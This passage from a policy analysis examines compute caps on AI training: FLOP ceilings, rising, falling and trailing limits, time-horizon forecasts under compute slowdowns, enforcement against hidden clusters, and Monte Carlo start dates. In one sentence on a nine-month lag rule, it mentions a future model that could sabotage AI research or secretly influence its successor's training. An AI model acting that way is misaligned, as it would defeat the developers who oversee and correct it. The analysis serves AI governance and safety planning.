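For these reasons, several other authors agree with Heim and Koessler that compute should play only a limited role. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls compute thresholds an unreliable proxy for risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers want thresholds to combine several measures, because scaling laws are only observed regularities. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), compute can move a model into a stricter class but never a looser one, because evaluators may find dangerous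 abilities in a model trained with little compute.

A government can still set a cap in FLOP if it treats the number as a temporary estimate and chooses one near the low end of the range. In the example, that is about 5 × 10^28 FLOP before any allowance for better methods. A cap at the logarithmic midpoint of the range would be about nine times higher and would depend on a slope that nobody has measured on current models.

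### How a compute slowdown affects time horizons

Chip supply may slow down without any cap, or a government may slow it on purpose. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long this would delay AI systems that can carry out long tasks. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of current methods, so A × C is effective compute. The first equation relates effective compute to the time horizon through a function F. The second equation describes how methods improve, where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods get better.

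Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stayed constant, this rate would fall as A rose. It can hold steady only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so efficiency must grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Growth is measured logarithmically here, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that efficiency would settle at this steady rate within months of a change, because compute is growing so fast.

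They then assume that F is a power law, meaning that 1% more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. This gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the equation becomes:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Time horizons therefore grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth does too. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, horizons should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. At OpenAI, the two have grown at nearly the same rate since 2018.

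If a developer's compute had been growing fourfold a year but could now grow only as fast as the world's chip supply, at 2.5-fold a year, its compute growth would fall by a third on a logarithmic scale. A horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every ten or eleven.

A slower chip supply reduces the growth of both C and E, while a cap on the size of a single run stops the growth of C but leaves researchers free to run more experiments. With λ/β at 0.95, time horizons would keep growing under such a cap, at 49% of their former rate. This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that methods researchers find in small experiments work just as well in large runs, an assumption that the findings of Gundlach and colleagues call into question.

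### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the steady growth of both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, each family's points should lie on a straight line on a log-log plot, and the two lines should have the same slope.

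Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope relating compute to performance explained 91% of the variation that remained once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the share explained rose to 95%.

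Most of the horizons in this test were estimated from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The researchers don't regard the result as decisive, because it covers only two families and some curvature remains. It also bears on only one of their assumptions. The slope within a family of models shows the effect of training compute when methods stay the same. It doesn't show whether a shortage of experimental compute slows the search for better methods, which is the second assumption and accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect.

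### The predicted delays

Whitfill and colleagues needed a forecast of compute to turn the equations into dates. They took OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate. On this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

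| Task length and success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |

Longer tasks have longer delays because more of the progress they need falls after the slowdown:

delay = years of progress still needed when the slowdown begins × (old growth ÷ new growth − 1)

Suppose growth halves at the start of 2028. A horizon that the old trend would have reached in early 2029 then arrives a year late, and one due in early 2032 arrives four years late. Requiring a higher success rate also lengthens the delay, because models reach a one-month horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%.

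The old trend was for time horizons to double every seven months. On its new tasks, METR finds that they have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

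The faster trend greatly changes the predicted delays. For example, if models have a horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, a month of work (about 167 hours) is 5.4 doublings away. They would reach it in early 2029 at the old trend's seven months per doubling, but in December 2027 at 131 days per doubling, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay would disappear, and the slowdown would affect only longer tasks, such as a project that takes a person a year.

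The change in pace is also a problem for the theory, which relies on horizons and compute both having grown steadily. Either compute for research grew faster than the paper estimates, or something other than compute accelerated progress. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. If so, horizons can grow faster than compute for a few years at a time, whatever the long-run relation between them.

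### AI systems that do AI research

In the second equation, better methods depend only on experimental compute, so adding researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. They consider their forecast valid only until such a process begins.

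Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, have since worked out when it would begin. AI research keeps accelerating without more people or chips if:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of ln(effective compute) > 1

The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. They estimate that both grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. Since the last term is 6.5 points, from Epoch's data, the middle term must exceed 0.15, hence their 15% threshold. Their 9% estimate of the actual gain is based on reports from Anthropic engineers that they worked four times as fast with the company's Mythos Preview model. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model released with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point.

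The engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the threshold could also be lower. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% would then be enough. Inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining depends on numbers that only the AI companies could supply.

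Other evidence from 2026 shows AI systems doing more of the work. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues report that models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, but rarely fix complex bugs. Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products or from people judging their own speed. An influential 2025 study found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

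Even an effect smaller than a singularity would weaken the forecast. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation and give them two-thirds of the weight. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of horizons by about 45%, so human researchers make little difference. AI systems that work as researchers could make a much larger difference. The table below applies the same equation to a developer whose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. It is illustrative and assumes that the reported productivity gains have built up since February 2025 and will continue at the same pace.

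| Source of growth in research labour | Yearly growth | Fall in horizon growth |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.6× | 43% |
| Staff, plus the top of METR's survey range | 2.8× | 26% |
| Staff, plus the gain Anthropic's engineers reported | 5.3× | 7% |

The bottom row probably overstates how much AI would help. In the equation, researchers can make up for missing chips without limit, but in practice they may run out of useful experiments that are small enough for the chips they have. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a slower supply limits how many of them a company can run. Both points favour the original forecast. Even so, the moderate productivity gain assumed in the middle row cuts the effect of the slowdown by more than a third.

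### Reasons to expect shorter or longer delays

The estimated delays will be too long if OpenAI's projection is too low. The projection dates from September 2025, before the rapid revenue growth of 2026. It also covers only one company. If a rival keeps expanding, the first model with a given horizon will come from the rival, and OpenAI's slowdown won't delay it. A company short of chips can also move some from serving customers to research, and Anthropic's spending suggests it has been willing to do this.

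The estimated delays are too short if extra compute helps less as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve, instead of a straight line, to the Llama and Qwen data. The curve fits slightly better and raises the estimated delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity could also lengthen the delays by making chips more expensive, because the projection assumes that a dollar will buy more computation each year. If most of the benefit of new methods appears only in very large runs, slower growth in compute would reduce efficiency gains more than the second equation predicts.

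The forecast delay from a compute slowdown also grows with the success rate required. A company that wants to hand a month of research to an AI system may need it to succeed far more than half the time, but an attacker who can try many times may need only a model that usually fails. For cyberattacks, it is therefore safer to base a date on the 50% horizon, or on one with an even lower success rate, and a slowdown delays these horizons least.

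Forecasts of the delay for a month-long task at 50% reliability range from zero to four years or more, depending mostly on which past trend continues. If a government plans for a four-year delay that doesn't happen, its cap will start after the dangerous model exists, whereas if it plans for no delay and progress does slow, the cap will only start earlier than necessary. The government should therefore base the latest safe start date on the faster trend, and allow for a slowdown only once measured time horizons show one.

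## Kinds of graduated cap and the schedules they imply

Once a government has estimated where the danger begins, such as the 5 × 10^28 FLOP in the earlier example, it has to decide what to limit. A cap can apply to the operations in one training run, the speed of the hardware, the number of chips that factories make, or the share of a company's computing power that goes to new models. The government also has to decide whether and how the limit will change. The limit can stay fixed, fall as methods improve, rise at a set rate, or follow the leading developers at a distance. Published ceilings on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand.

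### Ceilings on a single training run

The highest proposed ceiling is 10^27 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that the US government tell companies to stop any new training run that might exceed it. This would apply to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips. Within about a year, companies would also have to register all runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a common limit and set up an international agency to oversee it.

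Aguirre counts compute broadly, which closes some of the loopholes described earlier. He includes fine-tuning and data preparation along with the main training run. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, he also counts the compute used to train the large model.

When he wrote in March 2025, no model had used 10^27 FLOP. The largest run by the autumn of 2026 is between 5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so developers may already have passed his ceiling. He also accepts that a compute limit is a blunt tool that, unless quite low, is unlikely to prevent AI that could badly disrupt society. He intends it as a last defence against a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and relies on legal liability and licensing for less extreme systems.

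*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has the same ceiling. It would also require a licence above 10^25 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The plan would channel all development of the most advanced AI through one international institution. Aguirre endorses the plan but expects it to need more political will than his own.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, mentions 10^25 FLOP only as a number that regulatory proposals often cite, though the paper is usually associated with a ceiling at that level. Koopmanschap and Barten list that number as the ceiling, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

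*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, proposes the lowest ceiling. Its draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

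By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty cannot undo that training, so the draft lets people keep using existing models but forbids anyone to give one more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum.

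MIRI has explained separately why it chose such low figures. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and MIRI considers a ceiling that is too high much worse than one that is too low. It also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods will let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model.

One reader objected that politicians may find the number extreme, since it is well below the thresholds in European and Californian law. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety rather than political feasibility and wasn't committed to these exact figures.

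The table compares the proposals using the formula for how long a cap holds. It assumes, for illustration, that the danger begins at 5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licensing or monitoring from | Years the cap holds at 3× a year | Years at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 7.8 | 3.7 |
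| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 9.8 | 4.7 |

A ceiling a thousand times lower adds about six years at the slower rate of progress and three at the faster one. It also forbids nearly every large model that companies now train, so a government faces most of the drawbacks immediately but gets the benefit years later.

### Enforcing a low ceiling

A lower ceiling is also easier to break in secret, because a smaller cluster can exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimate that inspectors can no longer find a data centre if it is smaller than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts.

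At that size, a data centre needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building with such a small floor area. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

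Their sizes can be converted into training times. This illustration assumes the same chip speed and 40% utilisation as before:

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

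To enforce a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors need to find only very large sites. A ceiling of 10^24 is much harder to enforce, because a cluster in a building that looks like a supermarket in satellite images could exceed it in a month. To address this, the draft treaty would move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP at full utilisation, and five years at 40%.

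Deliberate concealment makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of the public record. They are more confident about new chips, because so few factories can make them that inspectors could register every chip. If so, governments mainly have to find the chips that companies bought before the agreement began, and there will be more of these with each year of delay.

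### Limits on speed

A ceiling on training doesn't restrict how a company runs a finished model, so Aguirre adds a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. The limit applies to a whole AI system, including any connected models. He measures a system's speed by dividing the compute behind each output by the time since the previous output. The aim is to stop an AI system from thinking and acting much faster than people can follow. A company might try to avoid the limit by dividing one job among systems that it claims are separate.

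*A Narrow Path* sets its speed limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, with a licence required from 10^17. If such a limit applied to a developer's training cluster, it would also restrict training. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at that speed, so the speed limit would constrain the developer long before they reached the ceiling.

As chips get faster, a fixed speed limit covers smaller clusters. Aguirre calculates that 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed at which he would require reporting, corresponds to about 1,000 H100s running a model but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A rule written for large data centres will eventually cover a few racks of equipment, so inspectors will have many more owners to deal with.

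Some proposals would build a speed limit into the hardware by restricting how many chips can exchange data quickly. That used to be a strong constraint, because the chips in a large training run had to exchange results constantly. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which a model trained across separate groups of chips, with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic, was about as good as one trained the usual way. They conclude that such restrictions may soon have little effect unless regulators also track the total compute of each run.

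### Limits on chips and buildings

Governments could instead limit the number of chips factories make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes production quotas, which the chip-making countries would agree on and divide among their manufacturers. It compares them to the quotas the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled medicines. Governments could raise or lower the quotas in response to new evidence of risk or changes in demand. The paper doesn't suggest how many chips the quotas should allow.

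A quota on chip production works slowly because it leaves existing chips in use. Suppose the world's stock of chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and governments freeze production at its current level. If the stock was 1 million chips a year before the freeze, it is 2.5 million when the freeze begins, and factories keep adding 1.5 million a year. The stock then grows 1.6-fold in the first year of the freeze, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Training runs could grow faster than the stock for a while, because a company can put a larger share of its chips into one run.

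A quota has an advantage over a ceiling on single runs because it also limits the compute for experiments, which should slow the search for better methods. But it does not distinguish between uses, so a hospital that wants chips to run an existing model competes for them with a developer training a new one.

Regulators could limit existing chips through what Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing. Each chip would get a budget of operations and, after using it up, would slow down or stop until its owner obtained a new licence. Manufacturers could probably add this to many existing chips within a year by updating their built-in software, though a determined, well-resourced owner might be able to tamper with it. Because each chip has its own budget, a developer could still split a forbidden run among many chips without any of them exceeding its licence.

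A moratorium on new data centres limits supply one step later, when companies need somewhere to put the chips. Governments have usually imposed moratoria because of data centres' demand for electricity and land. Singapore, for example, stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. But in December 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium to give democracy time to catch up with AI.

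A moratorium on building data centres is an imprecise cap on AI. Owners of existing data centres can replace old chips with faster ones, and a national moratorium may move construction abroad. It also doesn't limit the size of training runs in existing buildings. Its main advantage is that governments can set it up quickly, because they already have the power to refuse building permits.

### Shares of a company's compute

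*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project a week after the employees' letter, proposes regulating how companies divide their compute. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes its ideas as tentative. Its main proposal would require each leading developer to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

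The group sees a complete pause as a special case of the same rule, in which the minimum share of compute for outside customers is 100% and a company has none left for training. The group thinks the US government could introduce a pause almost immediately and then move to the less drastic version. The rule would let companies keep earning money and would treat all leading developers alike, so an administration could not easily use it against a company it disliked.

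Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from research that makes models more capable. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost, while its competitors would get the results for free. But a company may also leave its best methods out of research it has to publish, making that research less useful. The group therefore suggests letting companies withhold details such as a model's design. It would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it to 25% once the arrangement seems to work.

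The other main loophole is the work that companies do for customers. A developer could ask a friendly customer to generate training data and then buy it, or could train on records of customers' activity. The proposal would bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data. Auditors with the same access as employees would check that compute reported as serving customers is actually used for that.

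These shares would be a large change. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, and Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving them in the first half of 2026. Anthropic said that customers wanted more than it could supply, so it could probably find buyers for much of the additional compute.

The rule's weakness as a cap is that it limits a fraction of compute while the total keeps growing. If a company cuts research on better models from 50% of its compute to 5%, and its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that research will have as much compute as it did before the cut in two and a half years. With fourfold growth, this takes 20 months. To stop the amount from rising, a regulator would have to keep reducing the share.

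The rule also doesn't limit the size of a single run. With OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, 5% of a year's compute is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If the company put all of it into one run, that run would exceed Aguirre's ceiling and use more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4. This is an extreme case, because the company would have no compute left for experiments, but it shows why a government worried about one very large run would also need a ceiling.

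Another drawback, according to AI Futures Project, is that a constant share causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when the risk is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. Its simulations of these effects are more relevant to when such a rule should start. For the longer term, the group prefers limits based on risk assessments, which need more preparation.

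### Ceilings that fall

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap, so most of the proposals above allow for lowering it later, but they don't include a schedule. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can show that a larger model would be safe. He cites research finding that the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and concedes that a fixed limit would not be useful for long if the most capable systems improved at the same rate. Most estimates of the rate for language models are higher.

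Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes to the ceiling, and the United States and China can each veto them. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the body can change the ceiling immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments agree to keep it. A government that opposes a reduction made this way can therefore end it by doing nothing.

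This is a serious problem for a ceiling that has to fall every year. The cap weakens unless it is lowered, and each reduction needs a new agreement between rivals whose own developers it would restrict. Under a schedule of automatic reductions, each reduction would take effect unless both governments agreed to stop it, which they could do if progress turned out slower than expected.

A falling ceiling also reaches a practical limit, below which inspectors would have to watch small businesses and university departments. A ceiling that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls 10× a year would drop to 10^22 within two years. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many operations in a week. A ceiling that starts at 10^27 would take about five years to fall to 10^22 at 10× a year, and about ten at 3×.

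Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by restricting research into better training methods. MIRI expects regulators to be able to predict what a given amount of compute can do, but only once such research has slowed down. The ceiling can stay where it is if the restrictions work, but it has to fall quickly if they don't, and by then inspectors would probably know less about which methods developers were using in secret.

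### Ceilings that rise at a set rate

A government can also let training runs keep growing, but more slowly. The best-known proposal, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), would let the largest permitted training run grow by 0.2 OOM a year until 2050, which is 58% a year, or a factor of 100 every decade. Training runs were growing by about 0.5 OOM a year when the essay was published, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Before AlexNet, they grew by roughly 0.2 OOM a year.

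Nardo modelled the idea on the 2°C target in climate policy. Governments and companies could support the same number even if they disagreed about the reasons for it or the laws to achieve it. Nardo also argues that the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a technology like ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little extra benefit.

The limit starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022:

limit in a given year = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP

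Nardo chose a date in the past because, if the limit started from whatever developers had reached when governments signed an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay the talks. But the early date also makes the target much stricter than it sounds. The table in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets the limit at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 and at 10^25, the European threshold, in 2027. GPT-4 would not have been legal until March 2029, and by the same formula Grok 4 would not be legal until the middle of 2035.

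Readers of the essay doubted that anyone would agree to this. Companies without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept trailing OpenAI for six years. Starting from today's level would be easier to negotiate, but it would bring every later limit forward. A cap that grows by 0.2 OOM a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would reach 10^29 in early 2038, whereas Nardo's table reaches it in 2047.

Going from 5 × 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP takes a 200-fold increase, or 2.3 OOM. If the largest run grows fivefold a year (0.7 OOM), that takes 3.3 years. Under the growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year, it takes 11.5 years, a delay of more than eight years if only compute is considered. Fivefold growth is slightly faster than the historical rate, which Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates at 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the increase would take 3.7 years.

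Better methods shrink this gain dramatically. The question then becomes when effective compute reaches 10^29 FLOP, measured by today's methods:

years = log(200) ÷ (log of yearly growth in compute + log of yearly efficiency gain)

If efficiency grows 3× a year, the time without a cap falls to 2.0 years and the time with the growth cap falls to 3.4 years. The table applies the same formula to other schedules, and all of its figures are illustrative.

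| Rule for the largest run, starting at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Compute alone | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, growth of 5× a year | 3.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Rises 0.2 OOM a year | 11.5 years | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| Stays fixed | Never | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Falls 3× a year | Never | Never | 4.4 years |

If methods improve 3× a year, the growth cap delays the danger level by 17 months, but at 10× a year it does so by only seven. At the faster rate, a fixed ceiling delays it less than five months longer than the growth cap does. Only a falling ceiling gives a long delay, and even that eventually fails if governments underestimate how fast methods improve. In the bottom row, they lower the ceiling to match progress of 3× a year, but the true rate is 10×, so the ceiling holds for only 4.4 years.

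The delay is shorter still if the growth of training runs would have slowed anyway. If the largest run grew only as fast as chip supply, at 2.5× a year, and methods improved 3× a year, it would reach the danger level in 2.6 years without a cap. The growth cap would delay that by nine months.

To account for better methods, Nardo's essay suggests measuring each model's "effective training footprint", which is the number of operations used, multiplied by any large gain in efficiency. The limit of 0.2 OOM a year would then apply to effective compute, which would restore the full 11.5 years.

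But this means that the cap on operations has to fall over time instead of rising. If methods improve 3× a year (0.48 OOM) and effective compute is allowed to grow by only 0.2 OOM, the permitted number of operations has to fall by 0.28 OOM, or almost half, each year. If methods improve 10× a year, it has to fall more than sixfold. A regulator would also have to measure every efficiency gain soon after developers made it. One reader proposed measuring these gains with a basket of benchmarks, as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods.

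### Limits that trail the frontier

A limit can also stay a set distance behind the leading developers. In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of AI chips. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other rivals could buy almost none, and most other countries had limits on how many they could import.

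Under the final rule, each of these countries could receive the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027. A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance, which rose in steps to about 320,000 over two years. The department intended this allowance to keep such companies about a year behind the frontier. This makes the framework the closest a government has come to adopting a graduated cap, although it restricted chips rather than training and didn't limit the leading American developers at home.

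The two-year allowance illustrates how hard it is to set such a schedule. If a company used all 320,000 chips for one run of 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could train a model with 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Estimates for the largest run by autumn 2026 fall on either side of that figure. At fivefold growth a year, the company would be between six months ahead of that run and ten months behind it. The department had to fix the number of chips in advance, so the company's actual distance from the frontier depended on the department's forecast.

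The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It argued that the limits would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle group. The withdrawal shows how easily a new government can abandon a dated schedule of chip limits, but it leaves no evidence of how well such a schedule works.

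AI Futures Project suggests a different kind of lag, which would apply to the leading companies. Companies could use an AI model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. With capability rising by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the models used for research would be about 10 points behind the newest ones. The rule needs no forecast, because the limit moves as companies finish new models.

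The rule would also slow progress most when progress is fastest, because models nine months apart would then differ greatly in ability. The group hopes that people who doubt AI will soon accelerate its own development could support the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little. The rule should also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or secretly influence its successor's training.

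Such a rule sets no upper limit on capability, so it can slow the development of a dangerous model but cannot prevent anyone from training one. It is also harder to enforce than a limit on chips or operations, because auditors would have to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Writing software for a data centre might or might not count, and a company could label its research as safety testing if that were exempt. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop them if companies abused them.

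## When to begin: turning uncertain forecasts into a date

A government that has chosen a kind of cap still has to decide when the cap should take effect. Each forecast in the chain is uncertain, so together they give a wide range of possible dates for the first dangerous model. Choosing a start date within that range depends on how much worse it is to be late than early, and people who agree on the forecasts can still disagree about that.

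### Combining the forecasts

Without the set-up time, the formula from the opening example is:

years to the danger level = OOM still needed ÷ (OOM of compute growth a year + OOM of algorithmic progress a year)

The compute used in the largest training run might grow 2.5× a year, as fast as chip supply, or 4× a year, its long-run trend, which is a range of 0.4 to 0.6 OOM. Algorithms might improve 1.6× a year, as in Patel and Han's small experiments, or 10×, as Ho guessed, which adds 0.2 to 1.0 OOM. Effective compute would therefore grow by 0.6 to 1.6 OOM a year. In the earlier example, the danger level was 2 or 3 OOM away. Nobody has observed that level, so a wider range of 1 to 4 OOM is reasonable.

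| OOM still needed | Years at 0.6 OOM a year | Years at 1.1 OOM a year | Years at 1.6 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Plausible inputs give answers ranging from 0.6 to 6.7 years. A government with 0.6 years would have no time to negotiate a treaty, while one with 6.7 years could wait for the next election and still have years left.

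### From a range to a probability

The extremes are unlikely, because each requires both inputs to be at the edge of their ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates how unlikely they are. The forecaster decides how probable each value of each input is. A computer then draws a value for each input according to those probabilities, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The fraction of draws that reach the danger level before a given date is the estimated probability of reaching it by then. Kumar and Manning used the same method to forecast how many models would pass a threshold.

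To illustrate, suppose every distance from 1 to 4 OOM is equally likely, and so is every rate from 0.6 to 1.6 OOM a year. The chance that a developer can reach the danger level is then:

| Years from now | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6% | 22% | 40% | 58% | 73% | 89% | 97% |

The median is 27 months, which a forecaster could have found without a simulation by dividing the middle distance (2.5 OOM) by the middle rate (1.1 OOM per year). But the simulation also gives the 10th percentile, 14 months, and the 90th, just over four years.

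To find out which input matters most, a forecaster can vary one at a time and hold the others at the middle of their ranges:

| Input varied | Range | Years to the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the danger level | 1 to 4 OOM | 0.9 to 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.6× to 10× a year | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Compute growth | 2.5× to 4× a year | 2.1 to 2.5 |

The date depends most on the danger level, followed by algorithmic progress. Compute growth, which has by far the best data, shifts the date by only five months. More accurate counts of chips would therefore do little to narrow the forecast, although governments need them for enforcement. Better knowledge of the danger level would help much more, but it is hard to get. Barnett points out that researchers have only begun to work out how AI could cause a catastrophe, and that benchmarks often miss the abilities that matter, so it is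 hard to judge the level of risk from a test result.

The simulation depends on assumptions that the forecaster has to judge, because no data can settle them. These assumptions most affect the early dates, which matter most to a cautious government. If the forecaster assumes the danger level is anywhere from 0 to 4 OOM away, instead of 1 to 4, the median moves only from 27 months to 22, but the 10th percentile drops from 14 months to 4.

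The simulation also draws the inputs independently. A shortage of chips would probably slow both training runs and the experiments that lead to better methods, so growth in compute and algorithmic progress would tend to be slow together or fast together. This makes very early and very late dates more likely than they are in the simulation. The simulation also assumes a constant rate, which would be wrong if AI systems began to speed up research. If effective compute grew by 1.1 OOM in the first year and 1.6 OOM a year after that, a developer would cover the middle distance about five months sooner.

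### Choosing a start date

A government can turn such a forecast into a deadline by deciding what chance of being late it will accept:

latest time to decide = the date by which the chance of danger reaches the accepted level − set-up time

Suppose a forecast has a 10th percentile of two years and a median of four, and a cap takes a year and a half to set up. A government that accepts a 10% chance of being late has to decide within six months. If it plans on the median, which is the natural figure to quote from a forecast, it can wait two and a half years but has a 50% chance of being late.

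In the simulation above, the 10th percentile is 14 months and set-up takes 18, so the government should have decided four months ago. Even if it decides today, it has a 22% chance of being late.

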